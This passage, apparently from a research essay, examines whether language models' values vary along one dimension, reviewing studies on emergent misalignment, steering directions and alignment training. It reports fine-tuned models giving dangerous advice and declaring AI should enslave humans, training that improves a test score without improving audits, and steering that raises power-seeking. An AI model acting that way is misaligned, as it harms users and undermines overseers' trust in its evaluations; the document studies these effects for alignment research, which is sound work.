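A change can also spread across a model's behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes giving dangerous advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered as well as the flaws.

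Some people take this to mean that models have a single direction from good to bad, and that training on one bad behaviour moves a model along it. Psychologists similarly infer general intelligence from correlated test scores.

But a single training run compares only two states of a model, before and after, so it can't reveal more than one dimension, just as a comparison of wins and losses can't. Researchers would need to compare several kinds of training. Suppose training on insecure code raised the rate of deception by 20 percentage points, dangerous advice by 10 and hostility by 5. If training on bad medical advice raised each rate by half as much, one dimension would still be enough. If it raised them by 5, 20 and 5 points, there would have to be at least two.

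Soligo, Turner and colleagues made such a comparison in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a direction in one misbehaving model and removed it from others that had learned to misbehave from different data. The other models then misbehaved much less. This is better evidence for a shared direction than the breadth of any one model's misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that good and bad conduct differ in only one way. As with refusal, one direction can control behaviour that has several dimensions.

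Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied how far training in good behaviour carries over. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to almost nothing on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

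That last result is hard to explain with a single good-to-bad dimension. If the test and the audits both measured a model's position on one scale, training that moved the model along that scale should have improved its results on both. The training may instead have taught the models how to behave in situations like the test. Lindsey, of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

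Further good training might move a well-behaved model along a single general scale yet change few of its scores, because the model has little room to improve. This defence of a single dimension works here only if the models' audit scores left little such room. In any case, the number of behaviours that change depends on the training as well as the model. The same Claude models changed broadly after one kind of training and narrowly after another, so neither outcome alone can show how many dimensions their values have.

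### Knowing about values and having them

A language model might represent loyalty in detail because people write about it, without favouring loyal actions itself, just as a novelist can understand cruelty well enough to write a convincing villain without being cruel. Here, a model "knows about" a value if it can recognize and describe it, and "has" the value if its choices consistently favour it.

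Most of the studies of directions concern what models know about values rather than which values they hold. Reblitz-Richardson recorded activity while models read sentences and didn't ask them to choose anything. Yu and colleagues found their directions in the same way, including in base models, which will continue a text whatever values it expresses. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model may understand human values and how they are related without holding a consistent set of its own.

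Han and colleagues come closer to the model's own values because they compared how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered real users' questions with and without an instruction to prioritize a value. For each condition, they subtracted the model's average activity for answers that didn't express the value from its average for answers that did.

The two directions overlapped for every value. Steering along the uninstructed direction raised scores on an English values questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and steering along the instructed direction raised them by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. The uninstructed direction's effect fell to 0.23 points and the instructed direction's to 1.31. When the model answered in its own words, each direction kept about half its effect. A model therefore seems to use much of the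 same mechanism whether or not it was told to express a value, so finding that mechanism doesn't show which of the two is happening.

Even the uninstructed direction may not represent a lasting preference. It captures how the model's answers differ from one question to another, and an answer may mention safety only because the user asked about locks. This method could not find a value that the model expressed in every answer, because there would be no answers without that value to compare against.

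Steering can affect a model's actions as well as its questionnaire answers. In a set of text-based games, Han and colleagues found that steering along the direction for power increased power-seeking, while steering along the direction for benevolence reduced it. But an instruction to play a tyrant might also increase power-seeking, without showing that power was already among the model's values.

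In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue from models' answers that the models have values of their own. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values, and compared the scores with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's answers varied around a centre that proved hard to shift. Most models were further from every national group than any two national groups were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country did.

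These are stable tendencies in what models answer, which is part of having a value, but they may not carry over to what models do. Some of the evidence for stubborn preferences also has little to do with values, since it comes from a task in which models predicted the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as sharing a narrow core of values. Narrow here means that the answers vary little, not that they vary along few dimensions. If we halve every deviation from the average, the total variance falls to a quarter, but the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions, stays the same.

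Researchers need to compare models with each other to count the dimensions of the models' own values. Differences inside one model between sentences about loyalty and sentences about care reflect what it has learned about those values, not which one it usually puts first. Zhang and colleagues' data could give a first estimate. Each of the 106 models has an average score on ten values, and the covariance of those scores would give a participation ratio between 1 and 10. The analysis would have to treat models from the same company as related rather than independent. A better estimate would replace the questionnaire scores with the choices that models make in long tasks, where putting one value first means giving up something else.
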